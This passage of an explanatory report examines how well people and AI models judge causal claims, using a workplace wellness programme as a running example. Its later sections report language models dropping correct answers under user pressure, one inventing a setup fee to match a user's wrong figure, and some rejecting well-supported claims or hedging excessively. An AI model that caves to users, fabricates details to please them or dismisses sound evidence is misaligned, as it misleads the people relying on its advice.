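Whether the benefit lasts is less certain. Only 94 of the 397 students completed the follow-up, 28 of them from the critical thinking classes. The effect on the causal rule was still 0.83 standard deviations, but the follow-up used a different kind of question. Students read that water pollution had not changed a year after new regulations, and had to judge whether the regulations therefore had no effect. Those who rejected that conclusion had remembered that they needed a comparison, but the question didn't test whether they would reject a false claim of success.

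Students also chose their own classes, much as employees choose whether to join a wellness programme, so those who chose critical thinking may have been keener to learn it. But they did not start out better at it, and their scores improved sharply while the other students' scores hardly changed, so a difference in keenness is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The narrowness of the test is a bigger problem. Each time, it had one question per rule, and every question gave facts followed by a conclusion. Nobody knows how the students would do with a sales brochure, which isn't presented as a test of reasoning. Another weakness is that one of the researchers had taught the course.

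Shorter lessons have been less effective. Seifert's team gave advanced psychology students a worksheet about a study in which 84% of people in top-paying jobs had taken a second algebra course at school. Twenty US states had made the course compulsory because of that finding. The worksheet included a question about whether the groups might have differed in other ways, causal diagrams of the possible explanations, and an account of why the states' reasoning was mistaken. At first, 63% of students thought the states had made a good decision.

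The 97 students who completed all three weekly sessions got better at thinking of alternative explanations. When asked to draw possible explanations for a headline, they produced an average of 1.68 different ones before the worksheet, 2.44 immediately afterwards and 2.40 a week later. Their judgements changed less. The share of students who rated the support for a causal claim above the middle of the scale was 48% before the worksheet, about the same immediately afterwards, and 37% a week later. Bishop and colleagues calculate that the effect on these ratings was 0.05 standard deviations at first and 0.33 after a week. Seifert and colleagues call the improvement "substantial", which fits the diagrams better than the ratings. The study had no comparison group without the worksheet, so practice may account for part of the gain.

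People can know that correlation doesn't establish causation and still not apply that rule when they reach a conclusion. One student rated a study's support for its claim at 4 out of 5, then wrote that, as a correlational study, it "can't determine cause". Similarly, the readers in the Pennsylvania experiment accepted the note's point in one answer and wrote a causal summary in the next.

The largest trials took place in schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines three randomised trials with 244 schools and 11,344 pupils. Teachers in half of the schools attended a workshop of two or three days and then taught ten 40-minute lessons on nine principles for judging claims about health. Pupils passed the test if they answered at least 9 of 18 multiple-choice questions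 correctly. About 11% would pass if all pupils guessed.

Immediately after the lessons, the share of pupils who passed was 33.3 percentage points higher in the schools that taught them. A year later, the difference was 25.6 points, with 52.6% of pupils passing in those schools and 28.7% in the others. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of philosophy classes because the schools that received the lessons were chosen at random. However, 27% of the pupils missed the second test, which makes the evidence less certain. The pass mark was also modest. Only 15.5% of the pupils who had taken the lessons got 14 or more questions right a year later, compared with 2.4% of the rest.

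The teachers are more relevant to a manager because they were working adults. A year later, 73.1% of those who had attended the workshop and taught the lessons got at least 14 questions right, compared with 12.5% of teachers in the other schools. But the trained teachers had also spent a school term explaining the material to classes, which a manager on a short course would not do. There is less evidence about other adults. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* reports that systematic reviews have found only limited evidence that teaching critical thinking to motivated adults works, and that many adults are unlikely to be motivated.

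### Rejecting claims that are true

A manager who learned to answer every recommendation with "correlation is not causation" would never buy a useless programme because of a correlation, but would also turn down programmes that work. Dismissing a well-supported claim (over-rejection) can be the more expensive mistake. If a programme costs $600 per employee and saves $2,400, rejecting it gives up a net gain of $1,800, three times the $600 wasted by buying a useless programme at the same price. *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health* likewise points out that people who fail to act on reliable health claims can suffer unnecessarily and waste resources.

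The second Moldova question tests whether students reject arguments too readily. Trained students did not reject the better argument outright, but their average rating at the end of the semester was 3.97, a little below "moderate reason" and 0.27 points below the other students' average. Sixteen months later, the gap on a similar question was 0.49 points. Bishop and colleagues say that the training may have made students too sceptical or may have corrected their overconfidence. It is hard to tell which, because a comparison with a few similar countries is decent evidence but far from conclusive. In both tests, training lowered the ratings of weak arguments much more than those of better ones, so students mostly learned to tell weak arguments from better ones rather than to doubt arguments in general.

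Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025), in *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, looked for the related mistake of thinking that a correlation rules out causation. They told 124 students in an exam that a study had found a positive correlation between social media use and an aspect of mood, and asked what the students could conclude. Of the 123 who answered, 63% correctly said that either one might be causing the other. Only 6% said that the study showed a cause, so the usual lesson that correlation doesn't prove causation had worked. But 31% said that neither could be causing the other.

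The students treated weak evidence for a cause as proof that there was none. This isn't quite over-rejection, because a single correlation would not have supported a causal claim anyway. An employer who made the same mistake would take the gap between participants and non-participants as proof that the wellness programme was useless, and would see no point in a pilot. The mistake would be over-rejection in a case such as smoking and lung cancer, where a great deal of non-randomised evidence supports the causal claim.

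Stevens and colleagues suspect that the slogan is partly to blame, since students can easily hear "correlation does not equal causation" as "correlation means no causation". Teachers also tend to illustrate it with examples in which causation is plainly absurd, such as the link between ice cream sales and shark attacks. Stevens and colleagues suggest saying that correlation does not guarantee causation, and including examples in which the cause is real. They did not test these changes, and their evidence comes from one question asked at one small college. They also had no comparison group of untaught students, so the teaching may not have produced the mistake.

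Researchers seldom check whether teaching people to doubt claims has harmful effects. In *Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople's critical thinking about health choices*, Oxman, Cusack and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 reports on teaching the public to think critically about health. Only one described measuring a possible harm. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* lists greater distrust as a potential harm, because it may lead people to dismiss reliable advice. A fair test of such teaching has to include sound claims and mark people down for rejecting them, which the second Moldova question made possible.

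### Which questions a manager can answer

None of these experiments observed managers or officials deciding whether to buy something. The participants were mainly students, schoolchildren and online volunteers, and most read a paragraph or two about a matter that would not affect them. A manager has more at stake, has more time, and can ask the seller for more information. But the manager may already want the programme, and the brochure will not include a note about the study's weaknesses. Managers could therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

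However, the tests require different kinds of knowledge, and a manager can answer many of the questions without being a statistician. The table sorts the main questions by where the answers come from.

| Source of the answer | Question | Answer for the wellness programme, or where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | Would this be worth doing if it didn't change the outcome? | No, its purpose is to cut medical bills |
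| The recommendation | Whom does the evidence compare? | Participants and non-participants |
| The recommendation | Who decided which people took part? | The employees themselves |
| The recommendation | How likely must it be to work, given the price? | 25%, for a $600 fee and a possible saving of $2,400 |
| Local knowledge | How many of our staff could attend? | The shift schedule |
| Local knowledge | Would it replace something they already have? | Existing check-ups and benefits |
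| Local knowledge | Who would keep the savings? | The insurance contract |
| A specialist | Did the study follow both groups from the same date, and who dropped out? | The study's methods |
| A specialist | Did the researchers adjust for the right factors, and could a hidden one explain the rest? | The methods, and knowledge of why people join |
| A specialist | Could chance explain the result? | The number of people and how much their bills vary |
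| A specialist | What have other studies found? | A search of the research |

The first four questions require careful reading and one division. They are close to what the critical thinking classes taught, since a student who asks for the controls is asking whom the evidence compares. The four questions are enough to show that the evidence for the assistant's original recommendation is weak.

People can still make mistakes with these questions. If a brochure says only that a programme "reduces costs by $2,400", the manager has to ask the seller what the figure compares, and treat it as unsupported until the seller answers. A manager who sees the word "randomised" may also stop asking too soon, because a seller can take a comparison of volunteers from a randomised trial, as the Illinois figures showed.

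A manager who gets the right answer may still not use it. The readers who saw the note about cross-sectional studies knew the main weakness of the evidence, but most of them still wrote a causal summary. It may help if managers write down their answers and the reasons for their decision before signing anything. Charles and Kendall noticed that participants who also had to write advice for others chose correctly 50% more often than those who only had to choose, perhaps because they studied the table more closely. The study wasn't designed to test this, and some of the advice was still wrong, but asking a manager for a written answer takes little effort.

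A manager can answer the questions that need local knowledge better than a statistician can. An outside expert wouldn't know that the night shift has no cover or that the insurer keeps the savings until the contract ends. This knowledge is most useful when it consists of facts that someone can look up. A manager who instead asks whether the programme "makes sense for people like ours" risks being misled by the kind of story that misled Charles and Kendall's participants. The people in the restaurants were most likely to see a cause where it matched their expectations.

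The manager can also do part of the specialist's work by asking for the right figures. Comparing participants' medical bills with everyone else's in the year before the programme began takes no training, and at Illinois it would have revealed the problem. But similar bills in that year do not rule out every confounder, and if the seller says that the researchers "adjusted for differences", most managers cannot judge whether they adjusted for the right ones. Problems with the start date are even harder to notice. Experienced researchers overlooked one in the hormone studies for years, so a personnel department cannot be expected to find one from a brochure.

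A manager can reasonably learn when to pay for help. A specialist's opinion is likely to be worth the fee if employees chose whether to join, the seller claims to have adjusted for the differences between those who joined and those who didn't, and the contract is large. An employer with 1,000 staff would spend $600,000 a year on a programme at $600 a head, and could easily justify $5,000 for an independent review. With 20 staff, the programme would cost $12,000, and the review would add more than 40% to the price.

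## Can an AI apply the tests for them?

A small firm may not be able to justify paying a specialist, but an AI checker costs almost nothing. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading one study for bias cost about 25 cents with one model and one cent with another. AI checking is also fast, with ChatGPT-4o taking about 33 seconds per article in *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (2025).

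Models can also apply the tests when prompted. One sentence was enough to get most of the models in Okumura's experiments to name other explanations, and asking for caution worked on all but one of the models Isch and colleagues tested.

*Can AI help us fight the bullshit asymmetry?* (Stehlík, 2026) describes a case much like the wellness programme. Stehlík built a bot that follows a five-step framework for causal reasoning, and gave it a white paper from a company that sells technology to personnel departments. According to the white paper, the 100 large US companies with the best "employee experience" returned 5% more to shareholders over five years than other large companies. The seller never wrote "causes", but recommended investing in employee experience to improve performance. The causation could easily run the other way, since profitable companies can afford to treat their staff better.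 The bot raised several objections in a minute or two, and Stehlík thought they were precise. This is one anecdote, and only Stehlík judged the objections.

An AI can easily produce objections, but it is useful as a checker only if serious objections change its advice and it accepts sound evidence.

### Asking the same model to reconsider

The employer's simplest option is to ask the assistant to think again. Okumura's scores can't show whether this improves the advice, because a model got full marks for naming a confounder even if it still recommended the purchase.

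Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, come closer to testing whether naming a problem changes a model's answer. They gave five models 1,000 short stories, each containing a trap such as confounding or reverse causation. A second model, which did not know the right answer, criticised each response, and the first model answered again. In the strongest version, the critic named the type of error, and the first model had to draw a causal diagram before answering again.

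This procedure detected between 77% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained in the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy before criticism | Change after the strongest criticism | Detected errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9% | +0.9 points | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | −2.2 points | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | +0.9 points | 51.0% |
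| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | +9.7 points | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2% | +8.0 points | 55.2% |

So a model may well name a confounder without changing its conclusion. Criticism also made the models abandon 21% to 32% of their correct answers, which is why accuracy rose so little. These models are old, and a verdict on a short story is simpler than advice on a purchase, so the exact figures may not apply to an employer's chatbot today.

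*CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 5,000 such cases, proposes a standard for a good answer when the evidence is too weak. The model must name the type of problem, ask the question that would settle it, and decline to endorse the claim. An answer that does the first two but still endorses the claim fails. For the wellness programme, the model might say that healthier employees may have joined, ask what participants cost in the year before, and advise against counting on any saving until the employer has that figure.

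*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested a vaguer request to reconsider. Models judged whether the causal reasoning in 304 short cases was sound. The user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with messages such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned |
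|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.2 corrected 24 of its 37 mistakes but abandoned 34 of its 267 correct answers, so the challenge made it slightly less accurate overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from nearly always right to usually wrong. Geng and colleagues attribute the same figures to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear which version was tested. Only GPT-3.5, which had the most mistakes to correct, improved.

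The challenge shows only that the user is unhappy, whereas Okumura's sentence gave the model something specific to check. An employer should therefore ask a specific question, such as who decided which employees took part, instead of just expressing doubt. The question also shouldn't suggest the answer. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) warns that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that researchers can inflate a model's performance by including the right answer in the prompt. If an employer asks "Isn't this just because healthier people join?", the model's agreement shows very little.

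*Early Insights into Argumentation-Guided Causal Evaluation with the Help of LLMs* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into three prompts. In two of them, the model argues for and against the claim being causal. In the last, it compares the two arguments without adding anything new and gives a verdict, which can range from accepting the claim as likely to rejecting it. This makes it harder for a model to mention a confounder and then ignore it. Baroni and colleagues tried the method on the causes of energy use in AI training, and call their results preliminary.

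### Having a model grade the study

An employer who has the study behind a claim can ask a model to grade it. The standard tool for judging non-randomised studies of treatments is ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions). Reviewers compare each study with an imagined randomised trial, as in the target trial method. They answer set questions in seven areas, then rate the risk of bias in each area and overall as low, moderate, serious, critical or "no information".

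| Area | What a reviewer might ask about a wellness study |
|---|---|
| Confounding | Were healthier employees more likely to join? |
| Selection of participants | Did the study leave people out because of something that happened after the programme began? |
| Classification of the treatment | Did the researchers decide who counted as a participant before they knew the results? |
| Departures from the planned treatment | Did participants stop attending, or did others get similar help elsewhere? |
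| Missing data | Are there no bills for some employees, such as those who left the firm? |
| Measurement of the outcome | Did the researchers measure costs in the same way for both groups? |
| Selection of the reported result | Did they calculate several savings and report the largest? |

This work takes people a long time. A reviewer new to ROBINS-I can need up to seven hours for one study, and about three after some practice, according to *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024).

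Wang, Murad and Rajjo, with colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, tested whether models could grade studies in place of people in *Comparison of three large language models' ability to assess the risk of bias* (2026). They took 171 studies that two human teams had already graded and kept only those on which the teams agreed. The three models, which Adam and colleagues identify as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini-3 Fast and GPT-5.2 Instant, each graded every study twice.

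The models were fairly consistent. Claude gave the same rating both times in 79.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the area, and GPT, the least consistent, in 70.9% to 95.6%. They agreed with the human reviewers much less often. When Gemini gave the same overall rating twice, that rating matched the human one only 40.0% of the time, and GPT's did only 23.0% of the time. Claude's agreement was also poor, ranging from 14.4% to 68.5%. An employer who gets the same answer twice from a model has therefore learned little about whether it is right. Two of the three models were versions built for speed, and slower ones might do better.

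Human reviewers also disagree. Saadi and colleagues, from the same clinic, found 171 studies, evidently the same ones, that more than one published review had graded with ROBINS-I. Different review teams gave the same overall rating 63.0% of the time. Agreement was lowest on missing data (54.9%) and highest on departures from the planned treatment (70.3%). Kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.40 for the overall rating. Randomised trials are not necessarily easier to grade. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a kappa of 0.16 among experienced reviewers.

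Gemini, at 40%, is probably more than 23 points worse than a human team. The models were tested only on studies on which two human teams had agreed, and these were presumably the clearer ones. A third human team would probably have matched those ratings more than 63% of the time.

Adam and colleagues found much higher agreement, but in a test where high agreement was easy to get. They used 128 observational studies on the health effects of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Two people rated each study in eight areas as low, probably low, probably high or high risk, and resolved any disagreements. GPT-5-mini then received the same instructions and the passages the human reviewers had relied on. The last row of the table shows what a program would have scored by answering "low" every time.

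| Comparison | Same rating | Same side (low or high) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with the agreed human rating | 64.5% | 91.9% |
| Gemini-3 with the agreed human rating | 50.7% | 95.6% |
| The two human reviewers with each other | 81.2% | 97.5% |
| "Low" every time, with the agreed human rating | 91.8% | 97.5% |

Both models did worse than a program that rates every item "low" without reading the study, because the human reviewers had rated 924 of the 1,007 items "low". A more useful measure is how many of the risky items a model catches. Of the 25 items that the reviewers rated "probably high", GPT-5-mini put 15 on the high side. For each of those 15, it also put about five items on the high side that the reviewers had not.

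Some of those alarms were justified. An expert who could see both sets of reasons re-examined the 85 items on which GPT-5-mini and the human reviewers had disagreed about the side. The expert supported the human rating in 40 cases and GPT-5-mini's in 26, and chose a rating in between in 19. A model's warning can therefore be worth following up even though its grade is unreliable. Adam and colleagues likewise recommend using models to flag problems for people to judge, but not as independent reviewers.

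GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human reviewers in about a third of its ratings and more lenient in only 3%. It often treated missing information as a sign of bias, whereas the reviewers assumed that the researchers had followed normal practice. This strictness is useful for checking a sales brochure, because the employer can ask the seller for whatever is missing. But it could lead to rejecting sound studies that have brief methods sections.

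Models do better when the answer is written in the text. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* used a simpler set of eight questions on 30 studies, and three models matched the experts' answers 81% to 83% of the time. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested a checklist of what an observational study should report, using 17 articles on rheumatology. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting but less on complex items. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* describes the same pattern in earlier research on randomised trials, where accuracy exceeded 85% with explicit criteria but fell as low as 57% with a tool that required more judgement. An employer will therefore get more reliable help by asking a model what a study did than by asking it to grade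 the study.

### Using a separate auditor

A model that has just recommended a programme may defend its advice, or drop it as soon as the user seems displeased. Chang proposes having a second model check the answer instead, and designed the procedure to address both giving in to the user and rejecting sound claims.

To measure over-rejection, Chang gave the models 50 causal claims that the evidence supported and 50 that it did not.

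| Model | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

All five models would have looked excellent on a test made up only of bad claims. But an employer who used Claude 3.5 Haiku as a checker would have seen most well-supported programmes labelled unproven. Some psychology students made a similar mistake when they thought that a correlation ruled out a cause.

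Refusing to commit can be just as unhelpful. On 100 questions about what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-5.2 responded 92% of the time that the answer depended on missing information. It correctly rejected only 20% of the unsound claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo. Many of its "it depends" answers must have been right, though, since Chang counts only 15% of its answers as hedging too much.

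In tests of user pressure, most models kept their verdict when a user argued for a flawed claim, but changed it when the user told them to rethink. In Chang and Geng's arithmetic tests, a confident but wrong hint from the user did lower accuracy, by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

An auditor can make this worse. In one of those arithmetic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the fees on a house sale exceeded the budget by $9,500. Because the user had hinted at $11,403, a polite auditor praised the calculation but wondered whether the model had missed a setup fee. The problem mentioned no such fee, but the model added one to reach $11,403.

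In Chang's procedure, the auditor has no answer key. It passes an answer only if:

- the answer contains all the required parts;
- the parts do not contradict one another;
- the verdict follows from the reasoning;
- the verdict does not rest only on what the user believes.

Suppose a model writes that healthier employees were probably more likely to join the programme, and then concludes that the programme lowers costs. The auditor fails the answer because the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning. The model tries again with the auditor's criticism and an instruction to be sceptical and ignore the user's hints. If it keeps failing, it has to list the variables, sketch what causes what and state its main assumptions. Later, it also has to state what evidence would change its conclusion. Newer models needed an average of 1.8 retries, compared with 3.4 for GPT-3.5.

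Chang reports that the audit led models to accept more sound claims and reject more unsound ones on the what-if questions, and to answer "it depends" less often. Chang did not test which of the audit's several parts helped. Results from Chang and Geng's related audit ranged from a gain of 9.7 points to a loss of 2.2, so an employer can't assume that adding an auditor will improve the advice.

The main weakness is that the auditor checks whether reasoning is consistent, and consistent reasoning can be wrong. A model that overlooks healthy habits could write that participants cost less and nothing else distinguishes them, so the programme saves money, and that answer would pass. Chang and Geng found 51 causal cases in which no version of the audit corrected any of the models, because the reasoning looked rigorous but led to the wrong answer.

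The choice of auditor matters too, because a weak one may give false reassurance. Chang and Geng had two models judge the same answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By GPT-4o's judgments, criticism had produced a net gain of 30 correct answers, but by those of the stronger GPT-5.2, it had produced a net loss of 11.

### Testing claims against one another

Even when nobody can run an experiment, it may be possible to show that several causal claims can't plausibly all be true. Jahn and Janzing (2026) developed a way to do this in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*. Their method requires observational data on a set of variables and a claim about the direction and size of the effect between every pair of them.

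Their smallest example has three variables, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the variables are healthy habits, attendance at wellness classes and low medical costs. An AI claims that all three correlations are entirely causal: habits increase attendance, habits lower costs, and attendance lowers costs, each with a strength of 0.5. (A strength of 0.5 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation changes the outcome by half a standard deviation.)

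Each claim fits the data by itself, but together they imply too much:

- Habits affect costs partly through attendance. That route has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.25 for the direct effect.
- Since habits influence both attendance and costs, they create a correlation between the two of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, even if attendance does nothing.
- Adding the claimed effect of attendance gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, but the data show 0.5.

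The claims can all be true only if a hidden confounder happens to lower the correlation by exactly 0.125. Jahn and Janzing consider such coincidences implausible. Hidden confounders should generally explain less of the correlations in a model with more variables, because the model includes more of the real causes.

To score a set of claims on this idea, they square the part of each pair's correlation that the claim about that pair leaves unexplained. They then subtract the square of the part that all the claims together leave unexplained, and add up the results across all pairs. A negative total is evidence against the set. The table keeps both claims about habits at 0.5 and varies the third.

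| Claimed effect of attendance on low costs | Unexplained by that claim alone | Unexplained by all three claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.016 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | +0.028 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.188 |

The test gives evidence against the claim that the whole correlation is causal. But a programme with a moderate effect and one with no effect would both pass, so the employer can't use the test to find out whether the classes work. Jahn and Janzing themselves call a positive score inconclusive.

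The method was also tried on LLMs. Each model was given descriptions of seven national statistics, including literacy, income, smoking and life expectancy, and the correlations between them. It then estimated an effect for each of the 21 pairs. More capable models tended to score higher, but many models had negative average scores, while effects drawn at random scored positively.

A second version of the test uses claims without numbers. For example, if a model outputs the claims that classes increase exercise and that exercise lowers costs, it should also output the claim that classes lower costs. Only one set of the LLMs' claims was fully consistent, and it was uninformative because it linked every variable to every other.

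An employer won't have the data or the full list of claims needed for the formal test. Jahn and Janzing developed it for researchers, and suggest that AI companies could use it to train models or filter their answers. The employer can still use the idea by asking the model separately whether healthy habits make people more likely to join, whether they lower medical costs, and how much of the $2,400 gap is due to the programme. If the answers are yes, yes and "all of it", at least one is probably wrong.

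### What a user can verify

Even when an AI checks a claim well, the person using it may still make a bad decision. In Isch and colleagues' experiment, the feedback labelled as AI changed how readers summarised a study but had no clear effect on what they believed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of medical staff who used LLMs and found that people working with a model did not always do better than the model alone. An employer with no training in statistics would probably find it even harder to tell when to overrule a model.

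The models that did the checking in these studies are also older than the best models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on CausalDS suggest that it would grade studies and spot confounders better than those models did. But CausalDS gives the model a description of the causes, which a brochure doesn't include, so the employer still needs a way to check the output.

Reading a model's reasons can help people catch its errors. Lai and colleagues (2024) had two models grade randomised trials for bias. According to Applied Clinical Trials, they concluded that researchers could find and correct nearly all the errors by examining the models' reasons and comparing several assessments. However, those researchers knew how to grade a trial, and a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. Adam and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its rating.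 An employer is therefore safer checking facts than judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

| What the checker should state | How the employer can verify it | A mistake this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which study it relies on | Look up the title and read what the programme involved | The study doesn't exist, or tested something else |
| The study's design | Find the sentence that says who decided which people took part | The checker has called a survey a trial |
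| The comparison behind the figure | Find the figure in the study and see which two groups it compares | The figure comes from a trial but compares volunteers with everyone else |
| The most likely rival explanation | Ask the seller for a number that would reveal it, such as last year's bills | Participants already cost less before they joined |

The employer can ask the checker to quote the sentence that supports each fact, and then search for that sentence in the study. Models seem fairly good at finding such passages. When Adam and colleagues had GPT-5-mini choose its own evidence, the closest passage it chose was usually very similar in meaning to one a human reviewer had chosen, although the model may have missed others.

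The employer can also test whether the rival explanation affects the advice. Suppose the checker lists healthier employees joining as a possible explanation. The employer can ask what it would recommend if participants had already cost $2,400 less in the year before the programme, and if the two groups had cost the same that year. The gap gives no reason to expect a saving in the first case, and is stronger evidence of one in the second. If the recommendation is the same in both cases, the checker mentioned the rival explanation without taking it into account in its advice.

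An employer can't verify what the checker left out, such as a trial that found no saving or a confounder that nobody mentioned. The employer could give the same documents to another company's model without showing it the first answer. Adam and colleagues note that combining different models has improved the screening of abstracts, another part of reviewing research. But two models trained on much the same literature may miss the same thing.
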